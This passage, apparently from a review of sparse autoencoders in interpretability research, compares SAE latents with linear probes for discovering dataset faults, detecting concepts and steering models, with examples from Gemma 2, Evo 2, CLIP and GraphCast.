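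Researchers can also make some kinds of discovery with a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to look for faults in their datasets. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a top latent fired on punctuation, which led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They later found that a logistic regression trained on the same labels was also most active on punctuation. When a dataset has labels for an outcome, such as clicks or authorship, researchers can train a probe on the outcome and inspect what activates it. But the probe's single direction mixes all the causes, which an SAE can separate.

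Another dataset labels sentences as grammatical or not. The majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of its labels. On those sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text matched the majority vote much more often than logistic regression did, perhaps because the regression had learned from the faulty labels. The two methods were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse where the labels were right.

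The evidence that SAEs help with discovery has also been tested less thoroughly than the evidence against using them for detection. As with the protein labels, some latents will match an outcome by chance, so the final check on the hypotheses should use new data. Repeating the search with an SAE whose directions are random and frozen would also help show how many of the hypotheses depend on the SAE's training.

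### Comparisons that exist only for language models

The comparisons over 113 datasets and 500 concepts cover only language models, mostly Gemma 2. Results for other models are scattered across single tasks, but on detection they tend to be consistent with those comparisons. Evo 2's prophage latent did slightly worse than a classifier trained on the model's own vectors, and CLIP's original vectors classified images better than its SAE codes did. Latents have also begun to be used as search vocabularies for images. A method called BM25-V uses them for a rough first search, then ranks the results with the vision model's usual scoring.

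Steering results may carry over less well. Prompting was the strongest method on *AxBench*, but GraphCast doesn't take text prompts. A fairer baseline for GraphCast would be difference in means, which subtracts the average vector outside cyclones from the average inside them. Researchers already have the labels for this, since they used them to find the cyclone latent.
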